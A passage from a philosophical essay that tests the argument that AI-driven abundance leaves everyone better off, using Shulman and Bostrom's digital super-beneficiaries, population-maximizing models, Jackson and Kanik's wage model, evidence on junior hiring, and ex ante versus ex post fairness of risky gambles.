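Nozick's version of the sacrifice objection was meant to protect even someone as rich as Musk. If Musk acquired his shares fairly, Nozick holds that nobody may take them without his consent, however rich he would remain. Rawls's version probably was not meant to protect him, because Rawls condemned lowering the prospects of people who already have less, and here the wealth moves to those people. The usual examples of sacrifice are also very different from taking a billionaire's wealth and leaving him with $139 million. They involve an official handing an innocent man to a mob.

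So a defender of the argument from abundance can reasonably reply that losses to the very rich are not what troubles people about utilitarianism. But she then has to give up the claim that everyone gains and explain why some uncompensated losses are not sacrifices. For that explanation she will probably need a view about fairness, because a utilitarian counts a unit of well-being the same whoever loses it.

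The model can also include people who benefit from wealth to different degrees. Suppose a woman with a chronic illness gains half as much well-being as others from the same proportional increase in wealth. The maximizer gives her half as much wealth as each other person, which many people would find unjust. But because her share is fixed, her wealth grows in proportion to the total, and with enough growth she too becomes better off than she was at the start. If everyone's well-being is some multiple of the logarithm of their wealth, and the number of people stays the same, step 3 is true once the world is rich enough.

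### Illustration 2: a claimant who never has enough

Now add someone whose benefits from wealth never taper off. Each human's well-being is still the logarithm of what she has, but one claimant gains k units of well-being from every unit of wealth, no matter how much it already has. The maximizer gives a human more only while the next unit does her more good than it would do the claimant, that is, while 1/w is greater than k. So each human ends up with:

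w = 1 ÷ k

The world's total wealth doesn't appear in this formula. Suppose k is 2 and ten humans start with 1 unit of wealth each. Each ends up with 0.5. If the world has 1,000 units in total, the claimant gets 995, and if it has a million, the claimant gets 999,995. All further growth goes to the claimant, and the humans stay at half of what they had.

Leaving the humans with 1 unit of wealth each would lower total well-being by about 3 units. That is 0.15 percent of the total if the world has 1,000 units of wealth, and 0.00015 percent if it has a million. However small this share becomes, the maximizer still gets a higher total by halving the humans' wealth.

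The humans would have gained if k had been one-half, since each would have ended up with 2. Whether people gain depends on how much good their wealth could do elsewhere, because a maximizer lets a person keep a unit only if nobody else would benefit more from it. When everyone's well-being is the logarithm of their wealth, growth protects people, because a further unit does less good for everyone else as the world gets richer. But the claimant always gains 2 units of well-being from a further unit of wealth, however rich the world becomes.

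The claimant's benefit from each extra unit of wealth doesn't have to stay constant for this to happen, but it must not shrink toward zero. Suppose instead that the claimant's well-being were 1,000 times the square root of its wealth. The humans would be poorer than before until the claimant had 250,000 units, and would gain after that. A defender of step 3 therefore has to show that even the best remaining use of wealth becomes less and less valuable as the world gets richer.

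Nozick thought that utilitarianism would absurdly require us to sacrifice ourselves to "utility monsters", imagined beings who gain far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Critics have used the example ever since, usually as a hypothetical. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that AI could make such beings real. They consider the name "utility monster" potentially offensive, so they call a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being a "super-beneficiary".

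One of their reasons is speed. Computer clock speeds are millions of times faster than the firing rate of human neurons, so a digital mind with enough hardware might live through thousands of years of experience in one calendar year. If well-being depends on how much good experience a mind has, buying it more hardware is like buying a person more years of life. Shulman and Bostrom expect the benefit to be nearly proportional to spending at first, but they expect each further increase in speed to cost more as hardware approaches its technical limits.

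Their other reasons depend more on what well-being is. If it consists of pleasure, digital minds could be free of the boredom and tolerance that reduce human enjoyment. They might also feel more intense pleasures than people can. A few moments in a fire can deprive an animal of all its future offspring, while no single meal brings a comparable benefit, so natural selection favored extreme pain more than extreme pleasure. Engineers would not have to copy that imbalance. If well-being consists of getting what one wants, someone could build a mind that wants only a particular red button to be pressed at least once. Some philosophers would not count such an odd preference, but Shulman and Bostrom think that minds could also want ordinary things, such as friendship and knowledge, and find them in virtual reality using very few resources.

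These arguments concern what is possible, and some support a weaker conclusion than the model requires. A being that gains a great deal from wealth is easier to believe in than one whose gains never taper off. A mind that runs as fast as physics allows can't benefit from more speed, and a mind that wants the red button pressed has nothing more to gain once someone presses it.

The claimant could also be a human. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays written partly with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) suggests that great wealth may lead people to focus on the desires that take longest to satisfy. Someone who has every comfort might start wanting galaxies, and want the thousandth as much as the first.

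### Illustration 3: a maximizer that can create people

A single claimant may eventually have enough, but a maximizer could then create another. Total utilitarianism adds up the well-being of everyone who ever lives, so a new happy life raises the total just as a gain to an existing person does. Shulman and Bostrom cite the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought it hard to imagine one life millions of times as good as the best human lives, but not hard to imagine millions of times as many lives.

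Suppose a person who consumes c has a well-being of ln(c ÷ c₀). Here c₀ is the living standard at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. If the maximizer has wealth W and gives everyone the same amount, it can support W ÷ c people, and total well-being is:

total = (W ÷ c) × ln(c ÷ c₀)

With W set at 1,000 and c₀ at 1, the possibilities look like this:

| Living standard | Number of people | Well-being of each | Total well-being |
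|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 909 | 0.10 | 87 |
| 2 | 500 | 0.69 | 347 |
| 2.72 | 368 | 1.00 | 368 |
| 10 | 100 | 2.30 | 230 |
| 100 | 10 | 4.61 | 46 |

The total is highest when ln(c ÷ c₀) equals 1, which makes c about 2.72 times c₀. If people have less than this, the maximizer does more good by raising their living standard than by adding people, and the reverse is true if they have more. A larger W changes only the number of people, so each person still gets about 2.72 times c₀ however rich the world becomes.

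Suppose c₀ is $1,000 a year, and the maximizer controls the $6 quadrillion economy that Bostrom and colleagues imagined. Sharing it among 7.6 billion people would give them about $789,000 each. The maximizer would instead support 2.2 trillion people on about $2,700 each, because this produces more than 40 times as much well-being. The dentist who used to earn $150,000 would also live on about $2,700. Anyone who now lives on less than that would gain, and everyone else would lose.

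Software could multiply that quickly, unlike human beings. Digital minds might also need fewer resources, because they don't require food or housing and can use virtual goods instead. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's examples, the energy that supports a human for a month would support ten digital minds for a year, or 120 months of life instead of one.

In the model, the maximizer would replace people with digital minds even if those minds needed only slightly fewer resources. Suppose a digital mind's c₀ is half a human's. The resources that give one human a well-being of 1 would then give two digital minds a well-being of 1 each, so the maximizer would replace the human. Shulman and Bostrom similarly write that, from a simple utilitarian perspective, we should give everything to super-beneficiaries that already exist and "let humanity perish if we are no longer instrumentally useful".

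Nobody knows whether digital minds could have well-being. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 people, most of them experts in relevant fields, about computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median estimates were a 90 percent chance that such systems are possible in principle, a 73 percent chance that someone will eventually create them, and a 50 percent chance that this will happen by 2050. For 2040, the AI researchers and policy experts gave a median of 50 percent, but the seven professional forecasters gave 15 percent. Caviola and Saad acknowledge that people who expect digital minds soon may have been more likely to take part.

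The number of claimants also depends on which kinds of minds qualify. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) points out that digital minds might have strong desires but few or no conscious experiences. A maximizer of pleasure could ignore billions of such minds, while a maximizer of desire satisfaction would have to count them all.

Rapid copying of digital minds would be a problem even for governments that don't try to maximize anything. The last section described a payment of $40,000 a year to each of 7.6 billion people. Suppose a million digital minds qualify for the same payment, and their number doubles every month while the budget stays the same. After 13 months, there are more digital minds than people, and the payment falls to about $19,000 a year. After 23 months, it falls to $36. The minds would presumably do useful work, so the budget might grow too, but it would have to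 double every month to keep up.

Shulman and Bostrom make the same point about a universal basic income. An equal payment would fall until humans could no longer live on it, though digital minds still might. If a government instead tried to do as much good as possible with each payment, most of the money would go to the minds that are cheapest to support, because the money that keeps a human alive for a day could keep one of them alive for a year.

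Shulman and Bostrom see two ways to prevent this. Governments could favor humans over digital minds with equal moral status and greater needs, though people once used similar reasoning to justify oppressing other human groups. Or governments could limit copying, though similar limits on humans would violate reproductive freedom. They find limits easier to defend. If people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, they argue, societies would probably restrict the practice, perhaps by making parents show in advance that they could pay for each child's needs.

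A total utilitarian can't simply adopt this solution. Limits on copying would keep the existing population rich, but the maximizer in the model wants more people because the existing ones are rich. It would accept limits only if they raised total welfare, for example by preventing a war over resources.

### Illustration 4: a hundredth of a percent for humans

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide the resources of a future that contains super-beneficiaries. Option A gives everything to humans, option B gives everything to super-beneficiaries, and option C gives 99.99 percent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 percent to humans.

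For a total utilitarian, C is about 99.99 percent as good as B. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that, from an ordinary human perspective, C may also be more than 90 percent as desirable as A, because digital minds would make the world so much richer than it is today. MacAskill estimates that humanity could ever affect 20 billion galaxies, so a 0.01 percent share would be two million galaxies.

The 90 percent figure is more optimistic than it looks. Humans as a group gain under C only if wealth grows more than ten-thousandfold. After the thousandfold growth in Drexler's model, 0.01 percent of the total would be only a tenth of what humans started with. And if human well-being rises with the logarithm of wealth, the gain under C reaches 90 percent of the gain under A only after wealth has grown by a factor of 10⁴⁰. So the estimate makes sense only if extra wealth stops adding much to well-being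 far sooner than the logarithm implies. That is plausible, since it is hard to say what people who were already that rich would do with more.

A maximizer would still choose B over C, even though C could be wonderful for humans and almost perfect for a total utilitarian. The 0.01 percent that would make every human rich would do slightly more good if it went to super-beneficiaries.

One response is to relax the rule, so that a utilitarian need only choose an option that comes close to the highest total. C would then be permissible, but so would B, and humans would depend on which one the utilitarian preferred.

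### Would a utilitarian settle for second best?

Shulman and Bostrom think that people with different values should aim for C, and much of their case is about bargaining. Suppose total utilitarians and defenders of humanity are competing for control, and the winner takes everything. A utilitarian with a 50 percent chance of winning can expect about half of the best possible total, while C would guarantee her 99.99 percent of that total. She should prefer the compromise unless she is more than 99.99 percent certain of winning.

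MacAskill describes how such a bargain could work as a moral trade, an exchange in which each side gets more of what it values morally. People with ordinary values could turn the Milky Way into a utopia, and total utilitarians could have all the other galaxies. The utilitarians would give up one part in 20 billion, even less than under option C. He also suggests that AI could make unbreakable contracts, which would remove one of the main obstacles to such deals.

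These trades are easy when one side wants something small or specific, but much harder when both sides want as much as possible. Someone who wants to fill the universe with bliss and someone who wants to fill it with wisdom might agree on beings that are both blissful and wise. But if each has a precise and different idea of the best use of every galaxy, MacAskill expects them to gain little from compromising.

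Bargaining also makes threats possible. A ruthless party could threaten to create suffering unless the others give up their resources. MacAskill calculates that carrying out such threats with 1 percent of all resources would lower the value of the future by only two percentage points if suffering and happiness count equally. If suffering counts a hundred times as much as happiness, it would make the future worse than nothing.

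As a defense of step 3, bargaining has the same weakness as Drexler's argument about rivals, since a maximizer already in control has no reason to share. It could also raise the total by breaking any promise it had made. Shulman and Bostrom recognize this problem, saying that it is easy to describe a future in which humans and digital minds both flourish but much harder to keep one side from trampling the other later.

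Moral uncertainty gives the utilitarian a reason to share even if she is sure to win. Suppose she thinks there is some chance that the interests of existing humans matter most. If total utilitarianism is true, choosing C over B loses 0.01 percent of the possible value. If the human-centered view is true, the same choice gains 90 percent. If she treats the two views as having equal stakes, she should choose C as long as she gives the human-centered view at least about one chance in 9,000.

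This result depends almost entirely on the assumption of equal stakes. A total utilitarian could say that far more is at stake on her view, because it concerns billions of galaxies. If she counts its stakes as a million times greater, she should choose C only if she is more than 99 percent confident in the human-centered view. MacAskill shows that the choice of scale can change which option is best. He leans toward methods that give more weight to views without an upper limit on value, which would favor B. Shulman and Bostrom think it more plausible that an uncertain person should set aside at least some resources for existing humans.

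But a utilitarian who chooses C because she might be wrong about utilitarianism concedes that the theory recommends B. Her doubts make her less dangerous, but they don't answer the objection to the theory.

A defender could instead change what the maximizer counts. One proposal is that the value of the world has an upper limit, so that each further unit of well-being adds less value than the last. By itself, the limit only makes the difference in value between B and C smaller. B still ranks above C as long as more well-being is always at least slightly better. The limit matters more for gambles, because someone already close to it has little reason to risk what she has for more.

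MacAskill also argues that if the limit applies to the value of the entire universe, which may contain a great many other civilizations, anything humanity does is a tiny part of the whole. The curve is almost straight over so small a range, so the maximizer acts as if there were no limit. A limit on the value that humanity itself can add would avoid this, and if it were low enough, one flourishing solar system might achieve most of the possible value. But if good and bad things have separate limits, a civilization spread over 10²² stars could lose more than half of its possible value because one star's worth of resources went to something bad. A maximizer with this view would care little about giving super-beneficiaries more but enormously about eliminating the last traces of suffering, and it might get rid of humans because they suffer.

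Person-affecting views make a larger change, because they give us no reason to create people just because those people would be happy. A maximizer that counted only the well-being of people who already exist would have no reason to create 2.2 trillion people on $2,700 each. Shulman and Bostrom add that, on these views, we would have a duty not to create super-beneficiaries if doing so would harm existing people.

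This blocks the third illustration, but a strict person-affecting view also implies that we have no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of people who don't exist yet. Shulman and Bostrom expect most people to reject it for that reason. Milder versions give existing people extra weight without ignoring everyone else. The protection they offer depends on the size of that weight, because a large enough number of new people can always outweigh a fixed bonus for existing ones.

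Even the strict view stops protecting humans once digital minds exist, because those minds are then existing people too. Someone else may have created them, or they may have claimed few resources at first. A mind that runs at human speed could run a thousand times faster with more hardware, and the benefit would go to someone who already exists. The maximizer would then face the situation in the second illustration again, at least until the mind reached the limits of its hardware.

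So changing what the maximizer counts doesn't reliably protect humans, and bargaining protects them only while they have something to offer. Shulman and Bostrom consider whether people could create a large majority of happy digital minds that want to preserve protections for humans and to build the same motive into their successors. They ask whether it is wrong to engineer someone's preferences to secure their consent. They note that a programmer has to give a new mind some preferences, whereas a child has a natural starting point that parents could leave alone.

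The plan might well work, but it would do so by creating minds that are not maximizers, since they would refuse to take the humans' last 0.01 percent even if taking it would raise total well-being.

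## Who loses during the transition?

The four illustrations compare people's starting and final positions but leave out the years in between. Suppose AI halves a translator's income for ten years. After that, the country is rich enough to pay everyone a dividend, which brings her income to twice its original level. If she began on $50,000, she loses $25,000 a year for ten years and then gains $50,000 a year, so she makes up the lost money in five years. If her well-being rises with the logarithm of her income, making up the lost well-being takes ten years, because a year on half her original income lowers her well-being by as much as a year on double raises it.

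If she was 30 when her income fell, she has made up her losses by 50. If she was 60, she has to live to 80 to do so. If she dies at 72, after ten bad years and two good ones, she has lost overall. A survey of the country the next day would find that everyone is richer than they used to be, because it would not include her. The transition can therefore harm some people even if everyone who lives through it ends up better off.

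### How can wages fall while the economy grows?

In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, Jackson and Kanik (2026) sort workers into three groups by how their jobs relate to AI. Substitutable workers, such as translators and customer-service agents, do work that AI can also do. Complementary workers, such as machine-learning engineers, build AI and are also useful elsewhere in the economy. Other workers, such as doctors and teachers, neither build AI nor compete with it, and their wages rise in line with total output.

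A company that needs a document translated can hire a translator or buy the same amount of work from an AI system. If the translator costs more, the company buys AI. So as long as companies use both, a translator's wage has to equal the price of AI. Competition among AI producers keeps that price at what AI costs to build. If only complementary workers build it, and each of them can produce A units, then one unit costs 1/A of a complementary worker's wage:

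substitutable wage = price of AI = complementary wage ÷ A

When A rises from 2 to 4, a translator's pay drops from half of an engineer's to a quarter. Engineers' pay rises at the same time, because other companies have to match what AI producers offer.

The number of workers of each kind doesn't appear in the equation. Jackson and Kanik conclude that retraining translators as engineers would not narrow the pay gap, although it would help the people who switched.

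This example leaves out the doctors and teachers. It assumes that there are equally many substitutable and complementary workers, that both kinds of work count equally in producing final goods, and that each group earns 50 before AI arrives. In the model, substitutable workers then earn 50 ÷ √A and complementary workers earn 50 × √A. The last column shows the smallest tax on complementary workers' wages that would bring substitutable workers back to 50.

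| AI productivity (A) | Total output | Substitutable workers earn | Complementary workers earn | Tax required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0% |
| 2 | 106.1 | 35.4 | 70.7 | 20.7% |
| 4 | 125 | 25 | 100 | 25% |
| 16 | 212.5 | 12.5 | 200 | 18.75% |

When A reaches 4, output has risen by 25 percent and the substitutable wage has halved. A 25 percent tax can replace the lost wages and still leave complementary workers with 75, which is 50 percent more than they started with.

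The required tax is 1/√A − 1/A, which is highest when A is 4. It rises at first because substitutable workers lose a lot before complementary workers have gained much. It later falls because substitutable workers can't lose more than the 50 they had, while taxable wages keep growing. When A is 100, the required tax is 9 percent.

Compensation is hardest to afford early in the transition, before there is abundance to pay for it. When A is 2, output has risen by only 6.1, while substitutable workers have lost 14.6. Still, output is above its starting level of 100 at every later stage, so in this model a government could always compensate the losers in full without waiting for a richer future.

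Full compensation here means only that substitutable workers have the same income as before AI. For both groups to gain equally, the tax would have to keep rising, from 25 percent when A is 2 to about 47 percent when A is 16. Even a substitutable worker whose income is kept at 50 would get three-quarters of it from the transfer when A is 16.

The decline in wages can end. In another of Jackson and Kanik's examples, substitutable workers can also help to build AI, and all three kinds of worker count equally in final production. The substitutable workers' wage falls until AI has taken over all their old tasks, then rises with output. According to the model's equations, the wage is down 45 percent at its lowest point, and AI must become about six times as productive as it was at that point before the wage returns to its starting level. If AI can also do the substitutable workers' share of building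 AI, the wage has no such turning point, and the gap between the groups widens forever.

Taxing AI companies wouldn't raise enough money at first to compensate the workers who lose out. If a single company controlled AI in the worked case, its profits would cover those workers' losses only once A passed about 5.9. Before that, the government would also have to tax complementary workers, who gain from AI earlier than the company's owners do.

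These results rest on strong assumptions. Everyone in the model works the same amount however much they earn, so taxes don't discourage work, and collecting them costs nothing. If engineers responded to a 25 percent tax by working less, the government would need a higher rate. The model also assumes that AI still needs workers to build it. If it didn't, there would be no engineers' wages to tax, and the gains would go to the owners of whatever remained scarce, such as computing infrastructure, energy or land. Jackson and Kanik suggest that the government could tax those gains instead.

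The model also has no timescale. Raising AI's productivity, A, from 1 to 16 requires four doublings, which would take four years if it doubled every year and 40 if it doubled every decade. A 60-year-old translator could probably wait four years, but not 40.

### How long did wages lag in industrial Britain?

*Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) finds that British real wages, meaning wages adjusted for prices, stagnated in the first half of the nineteenth century while output per worker grew and the rate of profit doubled. The economic historian Robert Allen named the period after Friedrich Engels, who described workers who had gained little from decades of industrial progress in *The Condition of the Working Class in England in 1844*. Output per worker grew by 37 percent between 1800 and 1840, according to *Capital Accumulation, Technological Change, and the Distribution of Income* (Allen, 2005).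 Wages then caught up, rising by 123 percent between 1840 and 1900 while output per worker rose by 90 percent.

A worker who started at 15 in 1800 was 55 in 1840. The rise in wages came after most of his working life was over, though it made his grandchildren much richer than he had been.

The economic historian Nicholas Crafts disputes this account. He agrees that output per worker grew faster than what workers could buy with their pay. But he finds that labor's share of national income changed little, because wages kept pace with productivity when measured against the prices of what workers produced. In his view, workers fell behind mainly because the things they bought became more expensive compared with the things they made. He concludes that economists who want an example of labor-saving technology seriously reducing labor's share "must look elsewhere".

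Whether Allen or Crafts is right makes little difference to how the workers fared, because their pay bought about the same amount either way. It matters more for whether anyone could have compensated them. If Allen is right, profits had grown enough to pay for a good deal of compensation, but if Crafts is right, there was no such windfall to tax.

British wages stagnated rather than fell, so the average worker was no worse off in 1840 than in 1800, though an average can stay flat while some trades disappear. The period is better evidence that workers can wait decades for their share of growth than that growth makes most of them poorer.

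### Is AI already costing people jobs?

The best-known evidence about AI and jobs comes from the payroll records of between 3.5 and 5 million American workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) find no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in their sample grew by about 6 percent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. Even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, it grew by about 4 percent.

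The exception is people aged 22 to 25. Their employment fell by about 11 percent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, while it grew by about 10 percent in the other three-fifths. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as much as it did in the others. Older workers show no comparable gap. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks.

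Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these findings as early indicators, not proof that AI caused the decline. Employment among young people fell 17.9 percentage points further in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed. When the researchers control for remote work, education and exposure to interest rates, the difference shrinks to 8.0 points and is no longer statistically significant. Most of that reduction comes from controlling for education. Education could be a rival explanation, or it could be how AI reduces young people's employment, if AI is best at the sort of knowledge people learn in college.

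Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, blame remote work for the fall in junior hiring. They analyze 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. Occupations that are easy to do from home are mostly the same ones that AI can help with, so a study that measures only exposure to AI may pick up the effects of remote work. When Lambert and Schindler account for both, remote work still predicts a fall in the share of new hires who are junior, while the effect of AI shrinks sharply and often can't be distinguished from zero. They argue that remote work makes beginners harder to supervise and slows their learning, so companies have less reason to hire them.

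The timing also counts against AI as the cause. According to Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work alone, the gap for young workers falls only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. The gap has also kept growing, from 15 percent in the data for July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026, even though the shift to remote work happened years ago. Lambert and Schindler, whose data end in 2025, don't rule out strong effects of AI on the labor market.

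Recent graduates are having trouble finding work. KERA News' *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports that their unemployment rate was 5.7 percent in June, compared with 4.1 percent for all workers. But *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) finds that graduate unemployment did not spike in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, and did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who want a job but aren't looking for one adds nearly two percentage points to the rate, but the 2026 increase still isn't significant. Fairlie and Wu do find some sign that unemployment was higher where remote work was more available.

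These results can be reconciled. A graduate who trained as a programmer but works in a restaurant isn't counted as unemployed, but she doesn't appear on a software company's payroll either. In the payroll data, growth in young people's employment in less exposed jobs made up for most of the decline in exposed ones, and their total employment fell by only about 2 percent. AI could have changed which jobs young people get without leaving many of them out of work.

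The evidence so far gives some reason to suspect that AI has made it harder to start certain careers, but it does not show that AI has made a large group of people poorer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that companies have hired fewer young people but have not cut base pay or dismissed more of them. This loss differs from the one in Jackson and Kanik's model, where everybody keeps working and wages fall.

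People who were never hired are easy to overlook. The graduate in the restaurant never had a programmer's salary, so she has lost something only compared with the life she would have had without AI. The loss may also last, because people learn the skills for later jobs in their early ones.

### Can later wealth repay an earlier loss?

If the graduate receives a large dividend at 40, her life has the pattern that Rawls thought reasonable for one person, a loss at one time and a larger gain at another. A critic who cares about consent may still object, because the graduate did not choose the loss the way a patient chooses to visit the dentist. But she can no longer complain that only other people gained from her loss.

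The translator who died at 72 can complain that she was never compensated for her loss. Suppose the dividend goes to her daughter, who receives far more over her lifetime than her mother lost. The family as a whole has gained, but if we take the separateness of persons seriously, paying the daughter does not compensate the mother, because they are different people.

A defender could reply that parents want their children to do well. If the translator would gladly have given up ten years of income to make her daughter rich, then her daughter's wealth is partly a benefit to her, at least if well-being consists of getting what one wants. Many parents would gladly make that trade, but some people have no children, and others dislike theirs. And if the translator died believing that her daughter would be poor too, she didn't even have the comfort of expecting the money.

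Rawls discusses a more general version of this problem, in which later generations benefit from the work of earlier ones without making the same sacrifices. He notes that the Russian writer Alexander Herzen saw a kind of unfairness in this, and that a similar thought troubled Immanuel Kant. Rawls considers these feelings natural but misplaced. Nobody can change the fact that later generations can't do anything for the dead, so he focuses on how institutions deal with it.

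That answer is much less convincing for the translator than for medieval peasants, who could not have received a share of modern wealth. In Jackson and Kanik's model, the engineers get richer while the translators get poorer. The people who could compensate her are therefore alive when she needs the money, and if she dies without it, the order of the generations is not the reason.

Like the weaver who lost customers to a factory, the translator loses income without anyone using her, so Nozick would probably not object. He would object if a government taxed her to speed up the change on the grounds that this would increase the total gains. Rawls would be more troubled by the loss itself, particularly if she was already badly off. How much the transition matters to the sacrifice objection therefore depends on whose version of the objection we consider, and on whether someone chose the transition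 or it resulted from many separate purchases.

### What if the loss isn't money?

The translator may also have loved her work. Suppose she translated Hungarian novels into English for 30 years and still receives her full salary after publishers stop hiring her. She can keep translating at home, but she valued her work partly because readers depended on her, and they no longer do. Korinek and Stiglitz's proposal to subsidize jobs would help someone who misses having work to go to. It would help her less, because she would know that the publisher hired her for the subsidy and didn't need her translations.

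A community is even harder to replace, because compensation normally goes to one person at a time. If AI took over the work in a town where most people had call center jobs, each employee might receive enough money to live as well elsewhere. If many of them then left, the school could close and the choir could break up, and those who stayed would lose most of their friends even though their income had been replaced. The owner of the café may not qualify for any payment, because she never worked in a call center. Money can't replace neighbors, because their value to each person depends on what everybody else does.

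One reply is that people often give up vocations and towns for money, which suggests that these things have a price. But the people who leave voluntarily are the ones for whom the money was worth it, and others may have stayed because no offer was good enough.

The amount of compensation also depends on whether we ask what the translator would pay to keep her vocation or what she would accept to give it up. She might be able to pay no more than $10,000 a year, because she has little money, but refuse to give it up for less than $200,000. Since the vocation was hers, the larger figure is the one that would leave her no worse off. A very rich society could afford to pay sums that would be absurd today, but it still couldn't satisfy someone who would refuse any amount.

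A utilitarian can add that no society has ever protected people from every loss of this kind. Printing ended the work of many scribes, and few people now think anyone should have stopped it for their sake. This is a good argument against giving every translator a veto over AI. But it supports the view that some sacrifices are worth making, whereas abundance was supposed to make them unnecessary.

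### Could compensation arrive in time?

Many of these losses come from paying people late, so a government could remedy them by paying sooner. In the worked case, it could raise the tax as the substitutable wage falls, so that nobody's income ever dropped below 50. If output grew too slowly to allow this, the government could borrow. The money would still have to come from people alive at the time, but they would lend it willingly, and the country could repay them once it was richer. In effect, people who would die before the country grew richer would receive some of its future wealth.

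Wage insurance is one way to do this. It pays workers who have to take a worse job some or all of the difference between their old wage and their new one. When A is 4, insurance that covered half the difference would pay each substitutable worker 12.5 and require a tax of 12.5 percent. Workers would have 37.5 instead of 25, which is much better but still less than they had before. Only full coverage would leave them no worse off, but it would weaken their incentive to look for better-paid work. The model leaves out this effect, although an economy with enough AI might not need the extra effort.

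Insurance against losing a job to AI also requires someone to decide who has lost a job to AI. Economists with data on millions of workers can't agree on whether AI or remote work caused the decline in junior hiring, so an official is unlikely to be able to identify the cause from one applicant's file. A sensible scheme would therefore cover any large loss of income, whatever the cause. This would be more expensive, but the translator wouldn't have to prove that AI was the cause. The graduate who was never hired has no old wage to insure, so she would need something else, such as a payment to everyone her age.

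With measures like these, a government could probably prevent most lasting income losses, but some would remain. If compensation starts five years late and 1 percent of the affected workers die each year, about 49,000 out of every million will die before receiving anything. Slowing the transition would give governments more time to prepare, but people who die before the delayed benefits of AI arrive would lose something too.

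A maximizer also might not compensate the losers. In the worked case it would, if well-being rises with the logarithm of income, because the equal division from the first illustration would give everyone 62.5 when A is 4. But a translator who earns $50,000 starts far above the world average. Even after adjusting for local prices, world output per person would have to reach about three times its 2017 level before an equal division gave her $50,000 again. Until then, a maximizer that could move money freely around the world would leave her poorer than she was before AI.

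## Is a gamble fair if everyone expects to gain?

Someone who dies before compensation arrives ends up worse off, but her prospects may still have been good beforehand, since AI could offer enormous benefits along with some risk of death. A defender of the argument from abundance might therefore say that everyone gains because everyone's prospects improve.

Suppose ten people draw lots. Nine will gain 10 units of well-being, and one will lose 50. Before the draw, each person's expected gain is:

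0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4

The lottery is an ex ante Pareto improvement, meaning it improves at least one person's prospects and worsens nobody's. It is not an ex post Pareto improvement, because someone will end up 50 worse off. All ten people know in advance that someone will lose, but not who.

If it is enough that everyone expects to gain, the argument from abundance becomes much easier to defend. When everyone has the same chance of each outcome, each person's expected gain is the total gain divided by the number of people, here 40 ÷ 10 = 4. Any equal-chance lottery that raises the total therefore improves everyone's prospects. The sacrifice objection would apply only when some people face worse odds than others from the start.

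### Two ways to take people separately

Critics who take the separateness of persons seriously disagree about whether it rules out the lottery.

Contractualists hold that an act is permissible only if we can justify it to each person it affects. The philosopher Johann Frick defends an ex ante version of this view, on which we justify a risk to each person by pointing to that person's own prospects. In the lottery, each person weighs her own chance of gaining against her own chance of losing. Like a dental patient who accepts pain to avoid a toothache, she can accept the gamble for her own sake, without giving up anything for the other nine.

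Ex post critics reply that this comparison fails once the draw is over, because the loser gets nothing in return and the benefits go to nine other people. She can still complain, and hearing that she had a 90 percent chance of winning doesn't help her much.

A strict ex post view forbids too much. Suppose a tram would save a million residents some time every day but would eventually kill one of them. That person's complaint is far stronger than the complaint of anyone who would have a longer commute without the tram, so on this view the city could not build it, and could hardly allow cars either. The ex ante view explains why trams are acceptable, since a one-in-a-million risk of death is reasonable to accept for an easier commute.

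But the ex ante view seems to permit too much. Suppose a disease will kill five people in a town of a thousand unless doctors find a cure by performing a fatal experiment on one resident. If they choose him by lot, everyone's risk of death falls from 5 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. Everyone expects to gain, but most people would be horrified when the doctors came to kill the loser. An ex ante contractualist can answer that each step needs its own justification. By the time the doctors operate, they know who will die, and he gains nothing from the operation. This is a good answer, but it makes the fairness of a gamble depend heavily on when the loser becomes known.

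### Does it matter whether anyone can find the loser?

If the ten people have drawn their lots but nobody has opened the envelopes, each person still has a 90 percent chance of gaining, as far as anyone knows. The organizer can tell each of them that the lottery is in their interest. If she then opens the envelopes and finds that Maria has lost, she can no longer say this to Maria. She can therefore defend the lottery to everyone only while she doesn't know who lost.

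Whether the organizer should look depends on what she could do with the answer. If Maria can drop out while the others go ahead, the organizer should look, because nine people then gain 10 each and nobody loses. Similarly, a doctor should use a cheap genetic test that shows which patients a drug would harm. Skipping the test to keep quoting good odds to everyone would cheat those patients.

The case is harder when nobody gains unless all ten take part. Opening the envelopes then doesn't change who gains and who loses, so ex post critics conclude that it can't change whether the lottery is fair. Frick's side can reply that we have to justify our choices with the evidence available when we make them. I think this reply works when nobody could have identified the loser with reasonable effort, but not when the organizer chose to remain ignorant.

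AI creates losses of both kinds. Nobody can now say who would die in a pandemic that someone started with the help of AI. But we already have a fair idea which workers are likely to lose wages during the transition, so it would be misleading to tell a translator whose wages fell that she had simply lost a lottery.

If the loss in the lottery is money, the disagreement is easy to resolve. Each winner can give the loser 6, which leaves all ten people 4 better off. The gamble is then an improvement both ex ante and ex post. The winners cannot compensate a loser who has died.

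### Can anyone compensate the dead?

Bostrom and colleagues describe a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. She would share the risk from superintelligence even though she had no part in creating it, so they argue that fairness requires giving her a share of the benefits if things turn out well. They generalize this into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider arranging compensation for people put at risk by others, especially when those people could not be fully compensated after the harm, for example because they had died.

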